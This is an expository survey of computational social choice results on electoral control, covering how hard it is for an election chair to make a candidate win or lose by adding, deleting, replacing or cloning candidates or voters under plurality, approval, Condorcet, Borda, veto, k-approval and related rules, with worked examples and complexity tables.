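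Bartholdi and colleagues show that simple counting always gives the right answer when the chair adds or deletes voters. If C trails the leader by k votes, the chair needs to add k + 1 supporters of C. When deleting voters, the chair removes supporters of every rival who has at least as many votes as C, one more than the difference in each case. Each plurality voter's single vote is worth the same whoever else is on the roll, so the chair can sort voters into useful and useless ones, which is impossible with candidates.

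Under Condorcet voting, the chair can easily work out which candidates to delete, as explained earlier, but Bartholdi and colleagues prove that choosing which voters to add or delete is NP-hard. Each voter takes part in all of the head-to-head contests at once, so a new voter might help c against one rival and hurt c against three others, and the next voter might do the reverse. Under plurality, the interactions are between candidates, and choosing candidates is the hard problem. This contrast is good support for their explanation that the interactions cause the difficulty.

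### Stopping a candidate

A chair may only want to keep one candidate from winning. Under any rule that always elects somebody, this can't be much harder than making a chosen candidate win, because the chair can check, for each rival, whether that rival can be made to win or tie. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008), in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, note that under some common rules, blocking a candidate is quick even though electing a chosen one is intractable.

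Condorcet voting with extra voters is such a case. To make c the winner, the chair has to make c beat every rival, but to stop c, the chair only needs to add enough voters for one rival to tie with c. The following table compares the two rules, using "elect" for constructive control and "block" for destructive control.

| The chair's action | Plurality, elect | Plurality, block | Condorcet, elect | Condorcet, block |
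| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding candidates | resistant | resistant | immune | vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | immune |
| Adding voters | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | vulnerable |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | vulnerable |

Under plurality, choosing candidates to add or delete is NP-hard even for a chair who only wants to block someone. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved this by building another election from Hitting Set. The registered candidates are c, whom the chair wants to stop, and w. The spoilers again stand for the elements. For the puzzle with nine sets, their formulas give these voters:

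| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | c, then w |
| 59 | w, then c |
| 6 for each set, 54 in all | the spoilers in that set, then c |
| 2 for each spoiler, 10 in all | that spoiler, then w |

Without spoilers, c beats w by 118 to 69. If the chair adds s spoilers that together miss u of the sets, c gets 64 + 6u votes and w gets 69 − 2s. If the spoilers miss even one set, c has at least 70 votes, more than w can have. If they hit every set, c has 64 votes and w needs at least 65, which allows at most two spoilers. So the chair must again find b2 and b5, and w then wins by 65 to 64.

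No spoiler can overtake c, because none can get more than 56 votes. Only w can replace c as the winner, so the same election is also hard for a chair who wants w to win. Since c's score is always even and w's is always odd, the two can't tie. The proof therefore works under both the unique-winner and the co-winner convention, without the extra voters that the 1992 election needs.

The same example also covers deleting candidates. Suppose all five spoilers are on the ballot and the chair may remove at most three candidates. With everybody running, c beats w by 64 to 59. Removing b1, b3 and b4 leaves b2 and b5, and w wins by 65 to 64. Removing any other set of three or fewer candidates leaves c in first place. In general, the spoilers the chair leaves on the ballot must together form a solution to the puzzle.

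Without a limit on removals, a chair who wants to elect someone can remove everybody else. A chair who wants to stop c has no equally easy strategy, because c has to stay on the ballot and removing too many spoilers sends votes back to c. In this election, removing all five spoilers would give c a lead of 49 votes. Bui and colleagues adapted the proof to show that blocking a candidate by deletion stays NP-hard even when the chair may remove any number of rivals.

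## Which changes to the candidate list affect approval voting?

Under plurality, a chair can make the leader lose by adding candidates who have no chance of winning, because voters who switch to a newcomer stop voting for someone else. Under approval voting, voters can approve a newcomer without dropping anyone. If they keep approving the same candidates as before, the chair can stop the leader only by adding someone with at least as many approvals or by removing the leader from the ballot.

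### Counting approvals

Suppose ten voters would approve the people listed below. Only a, b and c are registered, while d and e are possible spoilers.

| Voters | Would approve |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | a, b, d |
| 3 | a, d |
| 2 | b, c, d |
| 2 | c, e |

The totals are 6 for a, 5 for b, 4 for c, 8 for d and 2 for e, so a wins among the registered candidates.

A chair who wants b to win gains nothing by adding d, e or both, because a still has 6 approvals and b still has 5. In any election where p isn't the sole winner, some rival has at least as many approvals as p, and adding candidates changes neither total. Approval voting is therefore immune to constructive control by adding candidates. It is also immune to destructive control by deleting them. If the chair deletes b, c or both, a still has 6 approvals and no remaining candidate gains any.

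The other two kinds of control can succeed. To make c win, the chair removes every other candidate with at least four approvals, here a and b. The chair must remove both because either would beat c. To stop a from winning, the chair adds a spoiler with at least six approvals, so d works but e doesn't. If no single spoiler has enough approvals, adding several won't work either.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved all four results. In the two cases where control is possible, the chair only has to compare approval totals. Under plurality, a chair can sometimes make a front-runner lose by removing minor candidates, but under approval voting the chair has to remove the front-runner.

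A chair who wants to hide the interference might swap candidates, so that the ballot stays the same length. *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections* (Zorn, 2025) studies control in which the chair must add exactly as many candidates as they remove. With fixed approvals, comparing totals is again enough. The chair can make b win by swapping a for e, but can't make c win, because that would take two harmless newcomers to replace a and b, and only e is harmless.

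### Why some rules are immune

Both immunities follow from the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which plurality violates. In the version Hemaspaandra and colleagues use, a sole winner must remain the sole winner when other candidates drop out, which is the same as immunity to destructive deletion. This also implies immunity to constructive addition. If adding spoilers made p the sole winner, p would remain the sole winner when they were removed, so the chair would have had no need to add them.

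Any voting rule is immune to constructive addition if and only if it is immune to destructive deletion. If adding D makes p the sole winner, then deleting D from the longer list stops p from being the sole winner. For the same reason, constructive deletion is possible under a rule if and only if destructive addition is.

Almost no sensible voting rule can prevent that second pair. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule "voiced" if a candidate who stands alone always wins. In any election with two candidates, at least one is not the sole winner, and the chair can make that candidate the sole winner by deleting the other. Adding the other back reverses this. A voiced rule can therefore be immune to at most two of the four kinds of control by adding or deleting candidates. Approval voting and Condorcet voting are both immune to two.

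Condorcet voting also satisfies the axiom, because head-to-head results, like fixed approvals, don't depend on who else is running. But under Condorcet voting, the chair can block a winner by adding a newcomer who doesn't win either. If a beats b head to head, and the chair adds a newcomer who beats a but loses to b, nobody wins. Under approval voting, a newcomer who stops a from winning always takes first place or ties for it.

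If voters' approvals stay fixed, approval voting has no spoiler candidates in the strict sense. Removing a losing candidate leaves the set of winners unchanged, a property that Peters (2021) calls independence of losers in *Approval Voting*, a Harvard lecture.

Approval voting most resembles Condorcet voting when voters have dichotomous preferences. Such voters divide the candidates into those they approve and those they don't, prefer everyone in the first group to everyone in the second, and are indifferent within each group. In a head-to-head contest between x and y, only voters who approve exactly one of them have a preference, so the margin equals the difference between the two candidates' approval totals. An approval winner therefore never loses a head-to-head contest.

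### Do approvals stay put?

All of this assumes that a voter's opinion of a is the same whoever else is running, and also that the voter's approval of a is. The second assumption is much stronger. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives an example in which 11 voters each approve only their favourite:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
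| 5 | a, b, c | a |
| 4 | b, a, c | b |
| 2 | c, b, a | c |

Candidate a wins with 5 approvals. If c withdraws and the approvals stay fixed, a still beats b 5 to 4, and the last two voters approve nobody. Menton calls an empty ballot perfectly rational for a voter who sees no difference between a and b, but these two voters prefer b. If they approve b once c has gone, b wins 6 to 5, as under plurality.

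In reverse, the example shows constructive control by adding candidates succeeding. With only a and b on the ballot, b leads by 6 approvals to 5. The chair adds c, the two voters switch their approval from b to c, and a wins. If they had approved both b and c, b would still have won. The immunity theorem assumes fixed ballots, so it protects a real election only to the extent that voters keep their old approvals when the candidate list changes.

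How much voters adjust their approvals when the candidate list changes probably depends on the question they think they are answering. Members of a hiring committee who must say whether each applicant is fit for the job have little reason to change their answers when another person applies. A voter in a two-way political race has a strong reason to approve exactly one candidate, even if they like or dislike both, because a ballot that approves both or neither has no effect. Horn's *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting* lists the prevention of agenda-setting among the rule's strengths. That claim is too strong if agenda-setting includes deciding who is on the ballot. The chair could still add d or remove a in the first example, and could do more if voters adjusted their approvals.

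The word "approve" also has no fixed standard. Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, make a theoretical case for the rule on the assumption their title names. A review of their paper in the MaRDI Portal, a mathematics database, doubts the assumption and gives this example, drawing on an argument by the voting theorists Balinski and Laraki:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
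| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If voters approve everyone who is at least acceptable, A wins by 5 to 4. If they approve only those who are at least good, B wins by 3 to 2. The reviewer concludes that the outcome is arbitrary, but the chair might also be able to control the election by changing the voters' standard. Suppose the voters start with the stricter standard, and the chair then adds a candidate whom all five find appalling. If they respond by approving everyone who is at least acceptable, A overtakes B, even though nobody approves the new candidate.

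### Rules that redraw the line

Several variants of approval voting build such adjustments into the count. In *sincere-strategy preference-based approval voting*, or SP-AV, each voter ranks all the candidates and draws a line below the last one they approve. If the list changes so that a voter approves everybody, the rule moves the line up to exclude the voter's last choice. If the voter approves nobody, the rule moves it down to include their first. Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe (2008), in *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, show the effect with four voters:

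| Voter | Approves when d is running | Approves when d is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b, c, a | b, c |
| 2 | c | c |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b |
| 4 | b, a, c | b, a |

With d on the ballot, c wins with 4 approvals, a and b get 3 each, and d gets none. Without d, b wins with 3 approvals, and a and c get 2 each. So d is a spoiler with no supporters, like the appalling newcomer above.

Erdélyi and colleagues proved that SP-AV is resistant to every kind of candidate control they studied. If every voter draws the approval line just below their first choice, SP-AV elects the same candidates as plurality from any list, because when a voter's favourite is missing, the line moves down to include their next choice. Controlling SP-AV elections by changing the candidate list is therefore at least as hard as controlling plurality elections that way.

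Menton objects that SP-AV may force a voter to distinguish between candidates they consider equal. His alternative starts from range voting, in which voters give each candidate a whole-number score from 0 to some maximum k, and the highest total wins. Since the scores are fixed, range voting has the same immunities as approval voting. *Normalized* range voting stretches each ballot so that the voter's favourite gets k and their least favourite gets 0. If a ballot's highest score is m and its lowest is n, a score s becomes

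k(s − n) / (m − n).

On a scale of 0 to 5, for example, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 5, 1.25 and 0. The rule ignores a ballot that gives every candidate the same score.

In Menton's example, the scale runs from 0 to 2. Seven voters give 2 points only to candidate a, four give 2 points only to b, and four give 2 points to c, 1 to b and 0 to a. Candidate a wins with 14 points, against 12 for b and 8 for c. If c withdraws, normalizing raises the last four voters' score for b from 1 to 2, and b beats a by 16 to 14. So a single grade between "no" and "yes" is enough to remove the immunity. Chavrimootoo and colleagues note that on a scale of 0 to 1, which has no such grade, normalizing has no effect and the rule is just approval voting.

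Fallback voting keeps each voter's approvals fixed but still loses approval voting's immunity, because it also uses the order of the approved candidates. As Rothe and Schend (2018) describe in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, officials first count each voter's top choice, then their top two, and so on, until someone has the support of more than half the voters. Whoever has the most support at that stage wins. If nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

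Suppose that one of five voters approves c and a, in that order, two approve a and b, in that order, and two approve only b. Without c, candidate a wins with a majority of three first places. With c on the ballot, a and b have two first places each and c has one. No candidate has a majority, so the count also includes second places, and b wins with four approvals to a's three. The voters' approvals of a and b are the same in both cases, but adding c moves a from first to second place on one ballot.

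Fallback voting is resistant to every kind of candidate control, according to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011). Menton proved the same for normalized range voting. *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi and Fellows, 2010) shows that the problem stays hard even when only a few changes are allowed. It is W[2]-hard, and no known method for such problems does much better in general than trying every set of changes of the permitted size.

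The next table tallies each rule's results under the unique-winner convention for 22 standard types of control, including changes to the voters and two-stage elections.

| Rule | Immune | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Plurality | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| SP-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Fallback | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Normalized range | 0 | 2 | 20 |

Papers in this field often present a high number of resistances as an achievement. Replacing a vulnerability with a resistance is a gain, but variants of approval voting also replace immunities, which Erdélyi and colleagues describe as unconditional protection. Under plain approval voting with fixed ballots, a chair can never make someone win by adding spoilers, whereas under SP-AV the chair can if they find the right ones. However, choosing plain approval voting doesn't secure this immunity if voters change whom they approve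 when the candidate list changes.

### Clones on approval ballots

Approval ballots contain no ranking, so clones need a different definition. Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, call candidates perfect clones if exactly the same voters approve them. This condition is stricter than being neighbours in everyone's ranking, since a voter may approve only one of two neighbours.

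As in the earlier example with nine voters, a perfect clone always ties with the original, so a copy of a winner also wins and a copy of a loser doesn't change who wins. Peters calls this property cloneproofness. Copies can still affect the outcome when officials break ties by lot. If a and b tie, each has a 1 in 2 chance of winning, but adding a copy of a raises the chance that a or its copy wins to 2 in 3.

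Brandl and Peters show that cloneproofness comes close to singling out approval voting among rules that use approval ballots. According to Peters's lecture, approval voting is the only such rule that is cloneproof, treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike, and is both *faithful* and *consistent*. A rule is faithful if, when there is only one voter, everyone that voter approves wins. It is consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters would each elect some of the same candidates, the combined group elects exactly the candidates they share.

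Cloneproofness is needed to exclude a rule that meets all four basic conditions. Under this rule, each voter has one vote and divides it equally among the candidates they approve. If one voter approves only x and another only y, the two candidates tie with one vote each. If a copy of x is then added and the first voter approves both, x and its copy get half a vote each, and y wins alone. Independence of losers can replace cloneproofness in the theorem, so a rule that meets the basic conditions and ignores losing candidates must also be approval voting.

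Perfect clones are rare when there are many voters, so Delemazure and colleagues measure how far candidates are from being clones. For a pair, they count the voters who approve one but not the other. In the election with ten voters, a and d are 2 apart, b and d are 3 apart, and a and b are 5 apart. For the group of a, b and d, one measure is the sum of these distances, 10, and the other is the largest distance, 5.

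Dividing candidates into a given number of clone sets of limited size is easy if the clones must be perfect, but NP-complete if they may be even slightly imperfect. The problem is still manageable when few candidates are running, because some algorithms have running times that grow steeply only with the number of candidates. An investigator could therefore still check whether someone had packed an ordinary ballot with near-copies.

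Both measures treat a missing approval as a deliberate rejection, which can mislead when voters have not considered every candidate. In the same election, c and e are 2 apart, as are a and d, but six of the eight people who approve a or d approve both, compared with two of the four who approve c or e. Two obscure candidates with one supporter each, and none in common, would also be 2 apart. Delemazure and colleagues suggest comparing only candidates whose approval totals are within a certain range.

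## What happens under Borda, veto and k-approval?

Under Borda, veto and k-approval, a candidate's points depend on their place in each ranking, so adding a candidate can change the other candidates' totals even if no voter changes their mind about anyone. Under approval voting with fixed approvals, adding a candidate doesn't change the other totals.

The 21 voters from the first section show this. Three rank the candidates A > B > C > D, five rank them A > C > B > D, seven B > D > C > A, and six C > B > D > A. Suppose D is a possible spoiler.

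| Rule | A, B, C without D | A, B, C, D together | Winner without D | Winner with D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 6, 0 | A | A |
| Borda | 16, 23, 24 | 24, 44, 38, 20 | C | B |
| 2-approval | 8, 16, 18 | 8, 16, 11, 7 | C | B |
| Veto | 8, 16, 18 | 8, 21, 21, 13 | C | B and C tie |

Under Borda, a voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Adding D therefore gives each other candidate one point from every voter who prefers that candidate to D. All 21 voters prefer B to D, but only 14 prefer C to D and 8 prefer A to D. B gains seven points on C, so it goes from one point behind C to six points ahead.

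Under 2-approval, D's entry lowers C's score from 18 points to 11, because the seven voters in the third group rank D second and C falls out of their top two. The other 14 voters rank D third or fourth, so their ballots count as before.

Under veto, adding D raises the scores of B and C. Without D, five voters rank B last and three rank C last. All eight rank D below both, so once D is added, no voter ranks B or C last.

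Deleting a candidate reverses these results. If all four candidates are on the ballot and the chair removes D, C becomes the sole winner under Borda, 2-approval and veto, even though D was never close to winning.

A scoring rule has a separate list of point values, called a scoring vector, for each number of candidates. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024) describe in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* how the chair lengthens or shortens this vector by adding or deleting candidates. With three candidates, veto and 2-approval have the same vector, (1, 1, 0). With four, the vector is (1, 1, 1, 0) under veto and (1, 1, 0, 0) under 2-approval, so adding D can only raise the other candidates' scores under veto and can only lower them under 2-approval.

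### Blocking a candidate

Under Borda, the points each candidate gains when a spoiler enters don't depend on who else is running, which makes it easy to stop a chosen candidate c. The chair picks a rival r and, for each spoiler x, subtracts the number of voters who prefer c to x from the number who prefer r to x. The result is how much r gains on c if x enters. In the example, B gains 21 − 14 = 7 points on C if D enters.

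The chair adds up to k spoilers, choosing those with the largest positive figures. If r still can't catch c, no other choice of spoilers would have worked for r, and the chair tries the next rival. The rival r can also be a spoiler, in which case the chair adds it first and has k − 1 additions left. Deletion works the same way, except that the chair removes the candidates with the most negative figures.

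Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes*, proved that Borda is vulnerable to destructive control by adding, deleting or replacing candidates. They called the result for replacing candidates "somewhat surprising" because the same problem is NP-hard under plurality and veto. They explained that any two consecutive places in a Borda ranking are one point apart. Under plurality the only gap is between first and second place, and under veto it is between the last two places.

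A small construction shows why blocking is harder under veto. Take the nine sets from the Hitting Set example, where the only solution with two elements was to pick 2 and 5. The registered candidates are c, whom the chair wants to stop, and w. The spoilers b1 to b5 stand for the elements, and the chair may add two of them. There are 19 voters:

- For each set, one voter ranks c first, then the spoilers outside the set, then w, then the spoilers in the set.
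- For each spoiler, two voters rank that spoiler last and the other spoilers just above. One of the two prefers c to w and the other prefers w to c.

Without spoilers, c has 5 last places and w has 14. Once any spoiler enters, c has none and every spoiler on the ballot has at least two. w still has one last place for each set that the chair's spoilers miss, so w ties with c only if the chair adds b2 and b5. Adding one voter who ranks c below everyone adapts this to the co-winner convention. As under plurality, the effects of spoilers overlap, because a second spoiler at the bottom of a ballot can't take over a last place the first has already taken.

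### Electing a candidate under Borda

Making a chosen candidate p win is NP-complete even under Borda. Elkind and colleagues proved this for adding candidates by a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem also used to prove the plurality result for deletion. Suppose the question is whether four triples from a given list cover each of 12 elements exactly once. The registered candidates are p, one candidate for each element, and a filler d. Each triple has its own spoiler candidate, and the chair may add at most four spoilers.

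The first group has one voter for each triple. This voter ranks the spoilers of all the other triples first, then the triple's three elements, then p, then the triple's own spoiler, then everyone else. If the chair adds that spoiler, p and the three elements each gain one point from this voter. The other voters in the first group rank the spoiler above every registered candidate, so no registered candidate gains points from them.

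The second group sets the starting scores. Its voters rank all spoilers last, so each added spoiler gives every registered candidate the same number of points. The voters come in pairs that favour one candidate. For example, if one voter ranks four candidates b, e, d, b′ and another ranks them b′, e, d, b, then b and b′ get 3 points each, e gets 4 and d gets 2, so the pair moves one point from d to e. With enough pairs, Elkind and colleagues can start p exactly two points behind every element candidate, with d and the spoilers too far behind to win.

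The next table leaves out the points that all of these candidates have in common.

| Spoilers added | p | Element candidates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 each | p loses |
| Three triples, no overlap | 3 | nine have 3, three have 2 | p ties |
| Four triples, no overlap | 4 | 3 each | p wins alone |
| Four triples, one shared element | 4 | the shared element has 4 | p ties |

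So p wins alone only if the chair finds an exact cover. If p starts one point lower, the proof works for the co-winner convention, because p then ties for first exactly when the triples form an exact cover.

Bartholdi and colleagues traced the difficulty under plurality to the way candidates interact, but this result shows that having to beat many rivals at once is another source of difficulty. The spoilers in this Borda election don't interact, since each one gives p a point regardless of the others. The problem is hard because each spoiler also gives a point to three of p's rivals, and the chair has to keep p ahead of all 12 at once. Adding voters under Condorcet voting is hard for a similar reason, since each voter takes part in every head-to-head contest.

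### Electing a candidate under k-approval and veto

For k-approval, Elkind and colleagues reuse the plurality theorem by adding dummy candidates. They turn any plurality election with at least two voters into a 3-approval election by giving each voter two dummy candidates of their own, whom that voter ranks first and second. The voter's third approval goes to their favorite real candidate among those running, the same candidate they would vote for under plurality.

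With 21 voters there are 42 dummies, two for each voter, and each dummy gets one approval. When there are at least two voters, a sole winner needs at least two votes, so the dummies never change who wins alone. A fast method for 3-approval would therefore give a fast method for plurality. The same padding works for every k, with k − 1 dummies for each voter. Blocking a candidate by adding spoilers is also hard under k-approval, as it is under plurality, because the two elections have the same sole winner whichever spoilers are added.

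The padding argument does not cover control by deleting candidates, because the chair could delete a dummy, and a voter who had approved it would then approve a second real candidate.

For veto, Elkind and colleagues use Exact Cover again. Each triple gets four voters who rank the triple's spoiler last. Three of them each rank a different element of the triple second to last, and the fourth ranks p second to last. Adding the spoiler therefore gives p and those three elements one fewer last place each. In the example with 12 elements, p starts with two more last places than each element candidate, so the arithmetic is the same as in the Borda table. Additional voters rank the spoilers last often enough that no spoiler can win.

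### The results together

The table below draws on *Towards completing the puzzle* (Erdélyi, Neveling and colleagues, 2021), which lists new and earlier results for many voting rules. "Erdélyi and colleagues" refers to that paper. R means resistant and V means vulnerable. "Sole" marks the unique-winner convention, "tie" the co-winner convention, and "both" a result that holds under either. A dash means the paper doesn't specify how it treats ties.

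| The chair's action | Plurality | k-approval, k ≥ 2 | Veto | Borda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding, to elect | R, sole: Bartholdi and colleagues | R, sole: Elkind and colleagues | R, sole: Elkind and colleagues | R, sole: Elkind and colleagues |
| Adding, to block | R, both: Hemaspaandra and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | V, both: Loreggia and colleagues |
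| Deleting, to elect | R, sole: Bartholdi and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | R, sole: Zhou and colleagues |
| Deleting, to block | R, both: Hemaspaandra and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | R, tie: Erdélyi and colleagues | V, both: Loreggia and colleagues |
| Replacing, to elect | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues |
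| Replacing, to block | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | R, –: Loreggia and colleagues | V, both: Loreggia and colleagues |

The only easy cases are for blocking a candidate under Borda. The choice between sole winners and co-winners matters little here. Zhou and colleagues note that similar proofs give their results for co-winners, and according to the 2021 paper, its proofs also adapt to sole winners.

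*Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* lists four earlier studies of control under Borda, by Russel (2007), Elkind and colleagues (2011), Loreggia and colleagues (2015) and Chen and colleagues (2015). By 2021 theorists had settled the complexity of all 22 standard types of control under the unique-winner convention. Borda is resistant to all 11 constructive types and vulnerable to 8 of the 11 destructive ones. The three exceptions involve splitting the candidates or voters into groups for a two-stage election in which tied group winners all advance. The two that split the candidates are among the rare cases where the convention changes the complexity, because blocking someone from winning alone is NP-hard but keeping them from even a tie for first place is easy.

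Constructive control by adding any number of spoilers under Borda, one of the last cases to be settled, is also NP-hard. The proof with the triples doesn't cover it. In that proof, each added spoiler gives a point to p but to only three of the 12 rivals, so without a limit a chair could often succeed by adding them all.

Limiting the chair to a few changes doesn't make the task much easier either. Zhou and colleagues proved that making a chosen candidate win under Borda by adding or deleting candidates is W[2]-hard in the number of changes, like control under fallback voting. The task is easier when there are few candidates. They credit Yang with proving that, for a class of scoring rules that includes Borda, the running time needs to grow steeply only with the number of candidates.

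The value of k matters much more when the chair changes the voters than when the chair changes the candidates, where the problem is NP-complete for every k. According to the list by Erdélyi and colleagues, electing a candidate under k-approval by adding voters is easy up to k = 3 and NP-complete from k = 4. Deleting voters is easy up to k = 2 and NP-complete from k = 3. They left open the complexity of replacing voters under 2-approval.

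### Voters who rank only a few candidates

Voters often rank only a few candidates. Zhou and colleagues study ballots on which each voter ranks at most t candidates and leaves the rest tied at the bottom. Borda then needs a rule for scoring the unranked candidates, and they consider three.

| Variant | First | Second | Third | Each unranked candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
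| Round down | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Control is easy if each voter names just one candidate. These ballots behave like fixed approvals, because a voter whose only choice is removed doesn't switch to anyone else. To elect p, the chair must remove every rival with at least as many supporters.

When t is at least 2, electing a candidate by adding or deleting others is NP-hard under all three variants, and W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of changes. Even short ballots let candidates affect one another's scores. Under the round-down variant, for example, a voter who ranks a and then b gives a two points, but only one if b withdraws. The problem is easy only when every ballot names a single candidate.

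### Swapping candidates

A chair can also replace candidates, keeping the ballot the same length, as in the earlier example under approval voting. In the example with 21 voters, suppose A, B and C are registered, and C leads B by 24 to 23 under Borda. If the chair replaces A with D, B beats C by 31 to 25. Besides concealment, Erdélyi and colleagues mention another reason for replacing candidates, which is that some bodies, such as a parliament, have a fixed number of seats and someone must fill each vacancy.

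Replacing candidates combines adding and deleting them, but its complexity doesn't follow directly from theirs. Loreggia and colleagues report a voting rule and a class of elections for which blocking a candidate is NP-hard by deletion but easy by addition and by replacement. Maximin scores a candidate by the number of voters on their side in their worst head-to-head contest. Under this rule, by contrast, Erdélyi and colleagues list electing a candidate as easy by deletion but NP-complete by replacement.

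Some hardness results do carry over from deleting candidates to replacing them. A rule is "insensitive to bottom-ranked candidates" if deleting candidates whom every voter ranks below all the others never changes the winners. Loreggia and colleagues proved that if making a chosen candidate win by deleting others is NP-hard under such a rule, doing so by replacing others is too. Suppose the chair may delete up to k candidates. If there are also k spoilers whom every voter ranks last, the chair can pair each deletion with an addition that doesn't affect the winners, so any fast method for the replacement problem would also solve the deletion problem.

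Under Borda, adding a candidate whom everybody ranks last doesn't change the winner, because each of the other candidates gains the same number of points. Under veto, it can change the result. If the chair added such a candidate to the race between A, B and C, the newcomer would take all 21 last places, and A, B and C would tie.

Erdélyi, Reger and Yang (2019), in *Towards Completing the Puzzle*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, use a companion result by Loreggia for adding. It also requires the rule to be unanimous, so that a candidate whom every voter ranks first must win. The election can be set up with k extra candidates whom everyone ranks at the top. The chair has to use all k deletions on them, because p can't be the sole winner while any of them remains. The chair can then only add k candidates, which is the problem of adding candidates. The pool also contains some candidates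 whom everyone ranks last, in case the chair wants fewer than k real spoilers.

The number of candidates is also fixed when each party nominates exactly one. Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025) report in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* that under k-approval, Borda and k-veto (where each voter withholds points from their k lowest-ranked candidates), it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of nominees lets a given party win, even if no party has more than two potential nominees.

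### When two problems are the same

Some of the many types of control might be the same problem under different names. Chavrimootoo and colleagues treat each type as the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. Two types "collapse" under a voting rule if these sets are identical, and "separate" if the sets differ by even one input.

Only control types with the same kind of input can be compared, which leaves 322 of the 946 possible pairs among the 44 standard types. Deleting candidates can be compared with deleting voters, since both problems start from an election, a candidate p and a limit, but not with adding candidates, whose input includes a list of spoilers.

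Under Borda, with all four candidates running, the 21 voters give B 44 points and C 38. A chair can make C the sole winner by deleting D, but not by deleting a single voter, because no ballot puts B more than two points ahead of C.

Control by adding candidates has four versions, because the chair may want to elect or block a candidate and may use either convention for ties. The two theorems by Chavrimootoo and colleagues in the first section imply that all four are different under every rule in the table.

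The control types that coincide under every voting rule all involve two-stage elections. Hemaspaandra and colleagues found seven such pairs in 2012. Carleton and colleagues later found 15 more pairs that coincide under approval voting or veto, and proved that there are no others under plurality, approval or veto. For each pair that differs, they gave a separate counterexample, sometimes with a computer's help.

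Chavrimootoo and colleagues replaced much of that case-by-case work with general theorems. They applied these to seven more systems, including Llull's rule, fallback voting and normalized range voting, and found 64 new coincidences and 1,901 new separations. When two control types coincide, a complexity proof for one also holds for the other. Researchers had sometimes missed this and proved the same result twice. Neither study covers Borda or 2-approval.

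## How hard is it to plan a winning set of clones?

In the control problems so far, the chair chooses from a pool of possible candidates whose place in every ranking is already fixed. A chair who clones instead decides how many copies of each candidate to enter, and the voters decide how to order the copies. Elkind and colleagues worked out how hard this problem is to solve under several voting rules. Under veto, a chair can always succeed and can quickly work out how. Under k-approval with k of at least 2, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any set of clones would work.

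### The model

As before, a block of clones takes the original candidate's place in every ranking. The block includes the original, so a block of four adds three candidates. The chair may clone rivals as well as the favourite.

Each extra clone has a price, and the chair has a budget. The price can depend on the candidate and on how many copies already exist, and an infinite price means nobody can copy that candidate. In one simpler version, clones are free, so the only question is whether any cloning would work. In another, every extra clone costs one unit, so the budget limits the number of extra candidates.

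Voters order each block at random, so a plan succeeds with some probability. Elkind and colleagues call a plan q-successful if the favourite wasn't already winning and, after cloning, the favourite or one of its clones wins with probability at least q. A 1-successful plan works however the voters order the clones. A 0+-successful plan works for at least one way of ordering them, that is, it would work if the chair could dictate the order. A tie for first place counts as a win throughout.

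In the earlier election with nine voters, five for a and four for b, copying a once under plurality lets b win or tie in 30 of the 32 ways a's supporters can divide between a and its copy. The plan is therefore 0+-successful and 0.9-successful, but not 1-successful, because all five may choose the same one.

If only a victory by the original candidate counts, the chance of success is divided by the number of its clones, including the original, because each is equally likely to finish first. In the same election under Borda, if b is copied once, b or its copy wins or ties for first place 51% of the time, but b itself does so only 25% of the time.

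Elkind and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting a near-copy of a real politician may be impossible. They think the model fits better when each party nominates several candidates, since voters who pay little attention to politics may see one party's nominees as interchangeable. A campaign manager can then choose how many candidates their own party nominates, and might get a rival party to nominate more by accusing it of giving voters too little choice.

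### Plurality

Suppose a has 40 first-place votes, b has 35, and the chair's favourite, c, has 12. The chair replaces a with four clones and b with three, which adds five candidates to the election. If a's supporters divide 12, 12, 12 and 4, and b's divide 12, 12 and 11, nobody has more than 12 votes and c ties for first.

In general, the chair replaces each rival a who has more first places than c with

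⌈score of a / score of c⌉

clones, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 40/12 rounds up to 4 and 35/12 rounds up to 3. No cheaper plan exists. Only clones of a can take votes from a, and if there were just three of them, one would have at least 14 votes. The method works whenever c has at least one first place. If c has none, cloning can't help, because it never gives a candidate new first places.

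Unlike the spoilers in the earlier proofs, clones of candidate a take votes only from a. The chair can therefore deal with each rival separately and add up the costs, in time proportional to the size of the input.

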